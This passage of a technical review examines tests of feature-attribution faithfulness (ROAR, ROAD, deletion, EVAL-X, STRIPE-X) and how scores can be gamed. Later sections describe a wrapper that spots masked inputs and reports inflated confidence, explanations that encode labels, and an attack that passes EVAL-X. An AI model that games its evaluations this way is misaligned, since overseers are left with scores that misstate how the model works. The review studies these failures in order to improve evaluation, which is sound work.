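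We can now replace the first score in each map with the sum of the two scores, and the second with slightly less than the sum. Since the sum is always 3, every map becomes, for example, (3, 2.9). The map no longer depends on Z, so it contains no information about the model. ROAR then removes the first pixel every time. The second pixel is unrelated to the label, so accuracy falls to 50%. If a model used the second pixel, the original map was right about it and the new map is wrong, yet the new map gets the better score.

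The example depends on which pixel the alteration favours. A rule that turned every map into (2.9, 3) would destroy just as much information but always leave the label in the image, so accuracy would rise to 100%. The example therefore proves that an uninformative map can get a better score, but not that blurring usually has this effect.

### Could smoothing make a map more accurate?

An estimate can lose information and still become more accurate. If a nurse takes a patient's temperature ten times with an unreliable thermometer, the average contains less information than the full list, but it is probably closer to the true temperature than any one reading.

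The same can happen to an attribution. Suppose a model uses the first three of six pixels in a row, and a noisy attribution gives the six pixels scores of 1.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2. The fourth pixel is wrongly ranked above the second, so the top three are the first, third and fourth. If we replace each score with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, we get 0.75, 0.80, 0.57, 0.43, 0.20 and 0.05, and the top three are now correct. The inequality still holds because the noisy map already contained the information needed for the right answer, but ROAR uses only the ranking, so it could not use that information.

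Real gradients seem to contain noise of this kind. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested how well a gradient predicts the change in a network's output when the input changes slightly. Filtering the fine detail out of the gradient barely affected the predictions, while shuffling its values or setting them to zero made the predictions much worse. They traced much of the fine detail to layers that shrink the image. It also appeared in an untrained network, so it cannot reflect anything learned in training.

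Filtering also improved scores in a test without retraining. Muzellec and colleagues subtracted the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so a higher score is better. For a ResNet-50, filtering raised the score from 0.18 to 0.28 for plain gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.35 for VarGrad. The team had chosen the filter's strength to maximise this score on other images, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

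A preference for blurry masks does not explain it, however. Muzellec and colleagues also scored random maps, some with a single soft blob and some with the same values scattered over the image. The scattered maps scored better, at 0.041 against −0.018 for the blobs. In the deletion part alone, where lower is better, the scattered maps scored 0.138 and the blobs 0.205. The test therefore penalizes blurry shapes, yet smoothing still helped. So at least part of the improvement that Song and colleagues found under ROAR could be a real gain in accuracy.

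### Random pixels and random blocks

Song and colleagues' stronger evidence for a shape bias comes from two control rankings that do not use the model. One removes single pixels at random, and the other removes one random rectangle with the same total area. The table gives the percentage accuracy after retraining on CUB-200.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
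| random single pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| one random rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

With half the image removed, the rectangle's ROAR score is almost 43 points better than the other control's. The whole difference comes from the shape of the mask and the nature of the photographs. Noise reduction cannot be the reason, because neither control contains an estimate that could become more accurate.

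When single pixels are missing, a retrained network can infer much of what they showed from the pixels next to them, but a rectangle can remove a bird's whole head, along with everything nearby that might have helped the network infer it. A rectangle that covers half the image must also be at least half as wide and half as tall as the image, so it always includes the centre, where photographers usually put the bird. A rectangle covering 10% can miss the centre, and the gap at that level is smaller, though still almost 10 points.

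The effect is the opposite of what Muzellec and colleagues found with a fixed network, probably because scattered gaps are unlike the training data of a network that has not been retrained on them. Researchers therefore cannot correct for shape the same way in both kinds of test.

These results also weaken the evidence for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that succeeded in Hooker and colleagues' original ROAR experiment. Both seemed to remove whole objects, while the random control removed scattered pixels. VarGrad easily beat that control on Birdsnap, reducing accuracy to 9.23% with 90% of the pixels removed, but removing a random rectangle of the same size reduces accuracy even further on CUB-200, another bird dataset. The datasets and training differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but beating scattered pixels is weak evidence for a method that removes compact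 regions.

### Measuring blur

Total variation measures how blurry a mask is by adding up the differences between neighbouring values, so a smooth pattern has a low total. In a 4 × 4 mask with half the pixels removed, a solid block of two columns has 4 places where a removed pixel touches a kept one, and a checkerboard has 24.

Song and colleagues compared the total variation of each method's masks, without added smoothing, with its accuracy under ROAR. Across the three datasets and three levels of removal, a linear fit accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, and blurrier masks tended to have lower accuracy. This is only a correlation, and methods with smoother maps might also be more faithful. To separate the effects of smoothness and faithfulness, a researcher could blur a random map until its total variation matches that of the attribution, then run both through the test.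 If the attribution still did better, its advantage would have to come from where it put the mask.

Published comparisons already include smoothed maps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses ROAD in both removal orders to evaluate several methods, including DAVE, which applies two kinds of smoothing to its maps by default. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses ROAD specifically to counter leakage, and reports that its method had the best combined score over the two removal orders on three classifiers. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) warns that deletion tests can reward the shape of the removed region. It also reports ROAD scores, and its own method scores better than seven others with ResNet-50. ROAD was a response to leakage, but smoothing improved scores under ROAD about as often as under ROAR. Song and colleagues recommend publishing the total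 variation of the masks alongside the scores, rather than abandoning either test.

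## Does a retrained model tell us about the original model?

Even if the gaps were hidden perfectly, ROAR would measure a different model from the one the attribution explains. The retrained model's accuracy depends on what the altered images still contain, whereas a faithful attribution depends on what the original model used. Cai and colleagues argue that a method does well under ROAR only if it finds every feature relevant to the task, which an explanation of one model doesn't have to do. The two requirements would coincide if a trained model used all the relevant features in proportion to their value, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

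### Information the original model never used

A model may ignore useful features because they are redundant, like the second column of the fever table, or because training stopped before it learned to use them. A retrained model can use these features, so an attribution that is faithful to the original model gets a bad score.

Using the same network design for both models reduces the risk that the retrained model will use information the original did not. Hooker and colleagues give the example of a linear model and a feature whose relation to the label is not linear. Neither the original nor the retrained model can use the feature, so leaving it in the data does no harm. However, the retrained model may still use information that the original could have used but did not learn to use in its particular training run.

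If a model explicitly selects its inputs, Hooker and colleagues recommend hiding the inputs it ignores before retraining. In the fever table, an engineer would blank out the second column before retraining. Removing the first column would then lower the retrained model's output from 1 to 0, as in the fixed model. The engineer can tell which column to blank out because the alarm's formula is visible. With an image classifier, people use attribution partly to find out which inputs the model ignores.

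### Features that count against the right answer

Cai and colleagues trace much of the distortion in ROAR to negative scores. Suppose a network recognises a handwritten 7. The bar at the top supports that answer and gets a high score, but the downstroke gets a negative score because it looks like a 1 and so makes 7 less likely. In an image of a 1, the same downstroke gets a high score. ROAR therefore removes the downstroke from the 1s but leaves it in the 7s, and a new network can learn that a visible downstroke means 7. Cai and colleagues show one MNIST image in which the negative pixels of a 7 form a 1, and another in which those of a 9 form a 4.

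They call such features secondary evidence. Two separate sets of features, S₁ and S₂, are the primary and secondary evidence for a class y if

I(S₁; y) > I(S₂; y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂; y\*) > I(S₂; y)

where I is mutual information and y\* is another class. The secondary set contains a good deal of information about y, but less than the primary set does, and it contains more about y\*. Their theorem states that removing the highest-ranked features increases the information that the secondary evidence carries about y.

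For example, a dataset might have 100 images, ten of each digit, with the downstroke in all ten 1s and five of the 7s. Of the 15 images with the stroke, 5 are 7s. After ROAR deletes the stroke from the 1s, all five images that still have it are 7s. The mutual information between the stroke and the class 7 rises from 0.06 to 0.19 bits.

This increase can easily happen, but it is not inevitable. The proof uses a first-order approximation, which is accurate only if images of the other class that contain the shared feature are a small part of the data. For example, a dataset might have 30 images in three equal classes, with the stroke in all ten 1s, in one 7 and in none of the third class. At first the stroke is useful mainly as a sign that an image is not a 7. After the removal, only one image has it, and the mutual information falls from 0.13 to 0.05 bits.

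Negative scores on the object itself can be correct, even though they may look like a fault in the attribution. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Suppose the digits 7 and 1 are the only classes and start with equal raw scores, so each has a probability of 50%. The downstroke adds 1 to the raw score for 7 and 2 to the raw score for 1. The probability of 7 falls to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, even though its raw score went up. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor.

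Hooker and colleagues' earlier results partly support this account. Squaring the scores makes the ranking depend only on their size, and it had lifted the basic methods to slightly better than random. For Guided Backprop, the gain with 90% of the pixels removed was 8.43 percentage points. Negative scores may therefore explain why the methods fell below the random control, but not why they stayed so close to it once the sign no longer mattered.

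### Four changes to the test

Suppose an attribution gives four features scores of 5, 1, 0 and −4, and the test removes two of them. ROAR removes the 5 and the 1, and leaves the −4 in place. Cai and colleagues examine four alternatives:

1. Rank the features by magnitude, ignoring the sign, then remove the top ones and retrain. In the example, this removes the 5 and the −4. Redundant features can still distort the result.
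2. Keep the top features and retrain, as in Hooker and colleagues' reverse test, where higher accuracy is better. This keeps the 5 and the 1, and the −4 disappears.
3. Keep the top features and fine-tune. Instead of starting from random weights, the researchers briefly continue training a copy of the explained model, using altered versions of 20% of the training images.
4. Keep the top features and fine-tune only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into class scores. The earlier layers stay exactly as they were, and 10% of the training images are enough.

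They also combine the first and last ideas, removing features by magnitude and then fine-tuning the head. In that version lower accuracy is better.

Cai and colleagues calculate that head-only fine-tuning is 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain because it uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the passes through the data. On their three small datasets, head-only runs lasted 10 passes, while full training lasted 30, 80 and 300, so the same arithmetic gives speed-ups of about 30, 80 and 300 times.

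Keep-and-retrain still measures a new model, and full fine-tuning measures a version of the explained model with all its weights updated. Head-only fine-tuning stays closer to the original because it keeps the explained model's internal features and trains only a new final layer, or head. Suppose the fever alarm were a network. If its early layers discarded the second column, a new head could not recover it. But if they passed on both columns and only the old head ignored the second, a new head could start using it, and the test would be wrong in the same way as full retraining.

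### Results on the small datasets

Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using a different network for each dataset. The table shows the average accuracy (%) over five runs with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Test and dataset | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and retrain, MNIST | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
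| Keep and retrain, CIFAR-10 | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| Keep and retrain, STL-10 | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
| Keep and fine-tune head, MNIST | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
| Keep and fine-tune head, CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| Keep and fine-tune head, STL-10 | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |
| Remove by magnitude and fine-tune head, MNIST | 32.87 | 22.07 | 23.05 | 11.35 |
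| Remove by magnitude and fine-tune head, CIFAR-10 | 19.12 | 20.04 | 20.30 | 19.65 |
| Remove by magnitude and fine-tune head, STL-10 | 15.30 | 13.20 | 14.50 | 13.16 |

Integrated Gradients has the highest accuracy in every test that keeps the top features, but in keep-and-retrain on CIFAR-10, its lead over SmoothGrad is smaller than the variation between runs. In the removal test on CIFAR-10, no method does better than random at this level.

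### Why does Integrated Gradients come first?

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients, because of the theory behind each method. They took the keep tests' agreement with this order as evidence that those tests work, and ROAR's disagreement as evidence that it does not. If the keep tests are chosen for this agreement, their results can't also confirm the order.

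Integrated Gradients also has an advantage in these tests because Cai and colleagues replace removed pixels with the value it uses as its baseline, or neutral input. The method multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so a pixel already at the baseline gets a score of 0. A plain gradient can give such a pixel a high score, although replacing it changes nothing.

The removal result on MNIST shows how large this advantage can be. Most of an MNIST image is black background. If the baseline is also black, as seems likely, removing 90% of the pixels by magnitude leaves a blank image. The accuracy for Integrated Gradients was 11.35%, with a standard deviation of 0.00. A classifier that always predicts 1 gets the same accuracy, because 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s. A control ranking that sorted the pixels by brightness, without access to the model, would blank the images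 just as well. Cai and colleagues used only a random ranking as a control.

They defend the shared value by arguing that most attributions depend on a baseline, and that removing features differently can bias the evaluation. This is a good reason to match the removal method to the baseline when testing Integrated Gradients alone, but it does not make the comparison with gradients and SmoothGrad fair, since neither has a baseline.

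Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline for Integrated Gradients but filled removed pixels with the mean colour, so their keep-and-retrain results offer a partial check. With 10% of the pixels kept, SmoothGrad reached 64.64% on Birdsnap and 83.30% on Food 101, while Integrated Gradients reached 62.64% and 82.35%. The two were almost level on ImageNet. Both easily beat random selection. Integrated Gradients still beat plain gradients on all three datasets, but it no longer came first. The networks and images also differed, so the baseline may not fully explain the change.

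Integrated Gradients does better when each method's top-ranked pixels are compared with its own bottom-ranked pixels. ROAR with 90% of the pixels removed keeps the bottom tenth of the ranking, and keep-and-retrain keeps the top tenth. Cai and colleagues suggest that a good method should give higher accuracy with the top tenth. Integrated Gradients passes this test on all three small datasets, by 2 points on MNIST, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 11 on STL-10. Gradients and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. Pixels with large positive scores and pixels with large negative scores both differ from the baseline, so the shared value does not obviously favour either end of the ranking. The results for Integrated Gradients are therefore reasonable evidence that the signs of its scores are meaningful.

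Mask leakage could still raise the scores when a test keeps the top features. This may be why the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients came first in Rong and colleagues' keep test with a fixed fill. Cai and colleagues also use a fixed fill. On MNIST, the pixels that Integrated Gradients keeps are mostly parts of the strokes, so the mask is a partial drawing of the digit. Freezing the early layers probably limits the leakage, because those layers were never trained on masked images, but layers trained to recognise objects may respond to outlines anyway. Researchers could check by painting all the kept pixels one colour and repeating the test. If accuracy hardly fell, most of it would come from the outline.

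### The failure on SwinT

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used two networks that others had already trained, ResNet-50 and SwinT. SwinT is a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows of the image. They also added more methods, including a smoothed form of Integrated Gradients that adds noise to the points along its straight line. The table gives accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed and only the head fine-tuned.

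| Pixels kept according to | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| random ranking | 12.98 | 8.01 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.08 | 27.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.74 | 9.92 |
| smoothed Integrated Gradients | 35.61 | 42.92 |

On SwinT, Integrated Gradients was barely better than random, and in the removal test it was slightly worse with half the pixels removed (47.98%, against 45.39% for random).

Cai and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The straight line may run through a long flat stretch where the gradients carry little information about the decision, or the effects of interacting features may cancel out. Their example of cancellation is f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The two features are equal all along the line, so both gradients are 0 there and both features score 0. Yet changing either feature alone to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise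 moves the points off the line, which may explain why the smoothed version did so well.

The explanation is plausible, but Cai and colleagues are inconsistent in blaming the method when their own test ranks Integrated Gradients below random, since they blamed the test when ROAR did the same. Still, the success of other methods on SwinT suggests that their test can detect useful rankings there. The results also show that sharing a baseline with the removal step does not guarantee a good score.

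### Training on masked inputs

Another remedy is to train a model to handle missing features before the test, using random masks that do not depend on any explanation. Hase and colleagues trained their text classifiers this way before computing any explanations. This training improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 percentage points.

Training on masked texts also changed the explanation scores. Hase and colleagues used a random search on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to find the words whose removal most reduced a model's confidence. Removing these words lowered confidence by 55.78 points in an ordinary model and by 31.62 points in a model trained on masked texts. The researchers reason that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find deletions that push confidence towards 0 or 1.

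Training on masked texts could even change how the methods ranked. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the methods were scored by how much confidence the model lost when it saw only the top-ranked words, so a smaller loss is better. With the ordinary model, LIME lost 20.00 points and Anchors, which searches for a few features that are enough to fix the prediction, lost 11.93. With the model trained on masked texts, LIME did better, losing 27.08 points while Anchors lost 30.96. The same model was both explained and tested here, so the scores apply to the model people would use, as long as they adopt the one trained on masked texts.

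In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of an existing model on randomly masked inputs. They use the same copy to test every explanation method, and because the training masks are random, the copy can't learn to infer the class from them. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, but never a larger share of the input than was masked in training. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels and the limit is 10%, a test that would normally remove 200 of the 400 highest-ranked pixels removes only 100. The researchers repeat the random removal and average the change in accuracy.

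Zheng and colleagues checked the test by adding noise to one explanation to make progressively worse versions, so they knew the correct order. The table gives the rank correlation between that order and the tests' results when the tests removed top-ranked pixels, with signs set so that 1 is perfect.

| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
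|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed model | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| random removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| random removal and fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. The sign problem cannot be the cause, because none of these explanations has negative scores. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to leakage through the masks and possibly incomplete training. All four tests recovered the correct order when they kept the top features instead of removing them, which supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping features.

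Random removal alone accounts for most of the improvement, and fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. The check is also fairly easy to pass. Noise makes a map rougher as well as less accurate, so a test that only rewarded smoothness would also rank the maps correctly. On two text datasets, the ordinary test with a fixed model did about as well as the new one. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how robust a model is to random masking, and using the simpler test if it is robust.

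Random masking can also change which features a model uses. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a copy of the fever alarm while blanking one column at random. The copy learns to read the second column whenever the first is missing, so removing the first no longer changes its output. An attribution of (1, 0), which is correct for the original alarm, then gets no credit. In their formal analysis, Zheng and colleagues assume a copy that predicts the label as well as the remaining features allow, which depends on the data. Hase and colleagues' training would also teach the alarm to use both columns, but the hospital would install that alarm, so an attribution that credited both columns would be correct.

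## What happens when methods are built to score well on the test?

A faithfulness score is easiest to trust when nobody has used it to design the method or the model it evaluates. Once people select or optimise for a measure, its link to what it stands for weakens, which is called the Goodhart effect. With explanations, this can happen when researchers try many versions of a method and publish the best score, search for the explanation that scores highest, or change the model so that the same explanation scores better. A method may also score better without anyone intending it, as blurred maps do under ROAR.

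### The best of many scores

Ten equally good versions of an attribution method might each have a true score of 0.30 on a test where higher is better, with random, normally distributed measurement errors that have a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest measured score will be about 0.30 + 1.54 × 0.02 = 0.33. With 100 versions, the factor is 2.51 and the highest score is about 0.35. A rival with a true score of 0.32, tested once, would usually score lower than that, despite being the better method.

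The winning version is no worse than the other 99, but its score is too high. In a second test on new images, its score would fall back to about 0.30 on average.

Tuning can also produce real gains on one test while worsening results on another. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports deletion and insertion scores for its attribution method from a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings. As the method divided images into finer patches, the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090 (lower is better), while the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340 (higher is better). Each figure is an average over 27 runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the changes. *Making Sense of Dependence* argues that deletion is the better test, which is also the one where its own method ranks first.

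### Searching for the best order

A deletion score depends only on how the features are ranked, so a program can search for the best-scoring ranking without computing an attribution. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, did this for ImageNet classifiers. They divided each image into 49 patches, started from one order and repeatedly swapped two patches in that order. They used simulated annealing, which keeps every swap that improves the score and sometimes accepts one that worsens it. Accepting some worse swaps helps the search move past orders that no single swap would improve.

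Wang and Wang scored each patch order by the area under the probability curve when the lowest-ranked patches are removed first, minus the area when the highest-ranked patches are removed first. For a ResNet-18 with removed patches set to zero, the search scored 31.69, while the best of eight existing methods, Grad-CAM, scored 16.24. For images cut into only 16 patches, they could also calculate an upper limit on the score, and the search almost reached it.

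The search produced poor rankings when it aimed only to make the probability fall quickly as the top-ranked patches were removed. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first also made the probability fall quickly, so those patches were not unimportant. Wang and Wang attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, because a search can lower the probability simply by making the image unlike the training data. Using larger patches reduced the problem, and so did optimising for both removal orders together. Wang and Wang offer the resulting orders as explanations in their own right, but they also question whether any explanation that maximises a metric is "the desired explanation".

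### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, two common scores measure how a model's confidence changes when it sees only part of the input. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, define them as

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Here x is the full text, e is the set of words the explanation highlights, and f is the model's confidence in the label it predicted for x. Higher is better for both.

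One of their examples is the review "I like this movie. The acting is great.", which a model labels positive with a confidence of 0.7. If the confidence is 0.4 without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The best possible comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 and the best possible sufficiency is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the two add up to at most 1. This limit holds at any confidence, because f(x) cancels in the sum and leaves f(e) − f(x without e), the difference between two probabilities. Higher confidence raises the maximum comprehensiveness and lowers the maximum sufficiency.

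Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, searched for explanations that maximise both scores on sentences averaging 19 words. To rank the words, they used beam search, which tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries each remaining word in the next place, and continues until every word has a rank. Comprehensiveness, averaged over every possible number of removed words, was 0.740 for the search and 0.682 for LIME, the best of the five existing methods they tested. The search also had the best sufficiency score and took slightly less time than LIME.

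Zhou and Shah then looked for signs of a Goodhart effect and found little harm. The search had to remove 25.2% of the words to change the model's answer, compared with 28.1% for LIME. It did worse than LIME when they compared each word's rank with the effect of removing that word alone. When they added noise to the rankings, its scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed competitive. In texts where they planted the decisive words, it found them about as well as LIME.

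Zhou and Shah's results may look better than Wang and Wang's because a short sentence has fewer strange orders to find than an image does. Zhou and Shah also optimised jointly for removing words and keeping them, and Wang and Wang likewise found the combined objective safer. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality has no reason not to use the search itself.

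Methods can also match a test without any search. In an MNIST experiment, Covert and colleagues showed that a test that replaces removed pixels with zeros favours attributions that do the same. When the test used a surrogate model to handle missing pixels instead, attributions based on that surrogate did better.

### A wrapper that changes only the confidence

Hsia and colleagues leave the explanation alone and change the model. Their method exploits the fact that a text with words missing is easy to tell from an ordinary one. They train a detector on three versions of each text: the whole text, the highlighted words alone, and the text without the highlighted words. For the two masked versions, the detector also learns to identify the label that the original model predicted. They then build a wrapper around the model, which handles each kind of input differently:

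1. Whole texts go to the original model, which answers as usual.
2. For highlighted words alone, the wrapper reports a confidence of 1 in the predicted label.
3. For texts without the highlighted words, it reports a confidence of 0 in the predicted label and 1 in some other label.

In the film review example, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and sufficiency would reach 0.3. The table gives the results on Movies, a set of film reviews, where each explanation highlights the top 10% of words. Attention explanations use the weights that the network's attention layers give to each word.

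| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, wrapped model | Sum of both scores, original model | Sum of both scores, wrapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlights on the wrapped model scored much better than LIME on the original model. Hsia and colleagues report identical scores for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ, which may be a copying error. But random highlights also did better on MultiRC, another set of reading questions, where they had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the wrapped model, compared with 0.31 for LIME on the original.

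Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness because it had more room to rise. Without the highlighted words, the original model's average confidence on Movies was still 77.7%, so the wrapper could lower it a long way. With only the highlighted words, confidence was already 85.8%, so the wrapper could not raise it as much.

The F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on whole reviews was 92.4 both before and after. On MultiRC it stayed at 71.4 with random highlights but fell slightly with the other three explanations, to between 70.3 and 71.0, presumably because the detector mistook some whole texts for masked ones. The explanations stay the same because whole texts still go through the original model. This is less clear for LIME, which queries a model with words removed, so running it on the wrapped model from outside might give a different explanation.

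The wrapped model does lose confidence when the highlighted words are missing, so in one sense the high scores are correct. But it probably reacts to the gaps rather than to those particular words, especially when the highlights are random. An evaluator could check this by deleting a different 10% of the words. If confidence fell just as far, the score would not be evidence that the highlighted words mattered.

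### When the choice of words gives away the answer

An explanation can also score well by encoding the label in its choice of words, even though those words are not evidence for it. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a program that highlights a period in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. A second program that uses this rule can recover every label, but a reader learns nothing about why a review is positive or negative.

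Ordinary training can produce such codes. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train two networks together, one to select features and the other to predict the label from the selection. One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each MNIST digit, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit. The selecting network had recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position, which the predictor had learned to decode.

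Retraining does not solve this problem, for the same reason it does not stop the leakage through masks that Rong and colleagues described. Here training even favours the leak, because a good code improves the predictor's accuracy.

To address this, Jethani and colleagues trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs in which every feature has a 50% chance of being hidden, regardless of the image. As with Zheng and colleagues' random masks, the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which features are hidden. The researchers then show it only the features that an explanation selected. When L2X selected a single pixel per image, accuracy fell from 96.0% with its own predictor to 11.4% under EVAL-X, close to guessing among ten digits. They also designed REAL-X, an explanation method that trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X. Its accuracy was 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7%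 under EVAL-X.

### The attack on EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp fall in accuracy between the method's own predictor and EVAL-X. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold for a sharp fall at 10% and tried to stay below it with explanations that use nothing from the explained model except its predicted label.

One of their methods counts how often each word occurs under each label in the training data. It then highlights the words in the review that are most typical of the model's predicted label. With ten words per review, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the method itself, so the explanation went undetected. Accuracy was 92.4% with 100 words but only 61.5% with one word, a clear failure.

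Their other method queries the evaluator and highlights any single word that makes it output the predicted label. With access to the evaluator, this matches the original accuracy exactly. Without access, someone can train a few similar evaluators and use their majority vote instead. With 50 words per review, such explanations scored 83.0% under EVAL-X, again within the threshold.

The highlighted words are often reasonable evidence about the review, because a word typical of positive reviews helps a reader guess that a review is positive. The attack mainly shows that EVAL-X cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model, since the same words would score equally well if the model had reached its answer in some other way.

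### A formal definition of encoding

Hsia and colleagues say that an explanation encodes if it uses only the predicted label from the model. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in terms of the explanation itself. An explanation encodes if knowing that the method selected certain features gives information about the label beyond what their values give.

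They illustrate encoding with three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time. If c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. An explanation selects a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should expect the label to be 1 with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. If they also know that the explanation selected a, they can infer that c is 1, and the probability rises to 0.9. The explanation therefore encodes information about the label in its choice of feature, beyond what the feature's value provides.

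A medical example from Jethani and colleagues has the same structure. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level makes a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the relevant image leaves out the troponin level that made it relevant.

Puli and colleagues say that a score weakly detects encoding if its best-scoring explanation never encodes, and strongly detects it if every explanation that does not encode outscores every one that does. ROAR meets neither requirement, EVAL-X meets only the weak one, and their own score, STRIPE-X, meets both. STRIPE-X is the evaluator's average log-probability for the correct label minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight times the mutual information between the label and the selection, given the selected values. We can work out the scores for the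 three-feature example using the weight of 20 from their experiments.

| Features selected | Accuracy after removal and retraining | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, depending on c | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always c | 70% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| c, together with a or b | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |

ROAR gives its best result, 50%, to both the encoding explanation, which hides c, and the explanation that reveals c. EVAL-X scores those two differently but still ranks the encoding explanation above one that always selects c. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last. Users would not always want this order, because c alone gives no information about the label, while the encoding explanation points to the feature that determined it.

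The attack on EVAL-X is compatible with Puli and colleagues' proof that the highest EVAL-X score rules out encoding, because the proof concerns log-probabilities from a perfect evaluator, whereas Hsia and colleagues measured the accuracy of a trained one. A prediction counts as accurate even if the evaluator only slightly favours the right label, but the log-probability keeps improving until the evaluator is as certain as the full input allows.

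A limit on the length of explanations can bring encoding back. In one experiment, the colour of some patches determined which of two animal photographs decided the label. Puli and colleagues let REAL-X select only one patch, and it always chose the deciding photograph and left out the colour. They also asked Llama 3, a language model, to explain its judgments of film reviews, some of which ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They told it to include every word it had relied on, but in more than 70% of cases it selected the right adjective and omitted the sentence that determined which adjective counted.

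### Are researchers still optimising these scores?

In 2024, Wang and Wang called insertion and deletion the most popular way to evaluate attribution methods, and both the scores and the searches remain in use. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) used deletion to compare more than 15 methods, though it did so to show that the ranking changes with the fill. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for an order of image regions and claim a new state of the art in faithful ordering on ImageNet. If the evaluation also removes regions and measures the same model's output, a high score partly results from the search's design.

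Some researchers have used the scores to train the model itself. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds versions of the insertion and deletion scores to the training objective, so the model learns to respond to added and removed pixels in ways that improve those scores. Like the wrapper, this changes the model being scored, but it isn't intended to mislead. If people then use the trained model, the scores do describe the model in use, but they are no longer an independent check because the model was trained to improve them.

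### Do retraining and hidden tests prevent gaming?

Retraining is an effective defence against the wrapper. ROAR scores only newly trained models, so the wrapped model's confidence on masked text doesn't affect the result. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* also trains its own model, using images with one patch deleted, and compares the attributions with changes in that model's output. Training a new model works well for comparing attribution methods, but it can't validate the explanations of a model that someone else has supplied. Neither approach would reveal that the supplied model had a wrapper, and ROAR can still be gamed by encoding.

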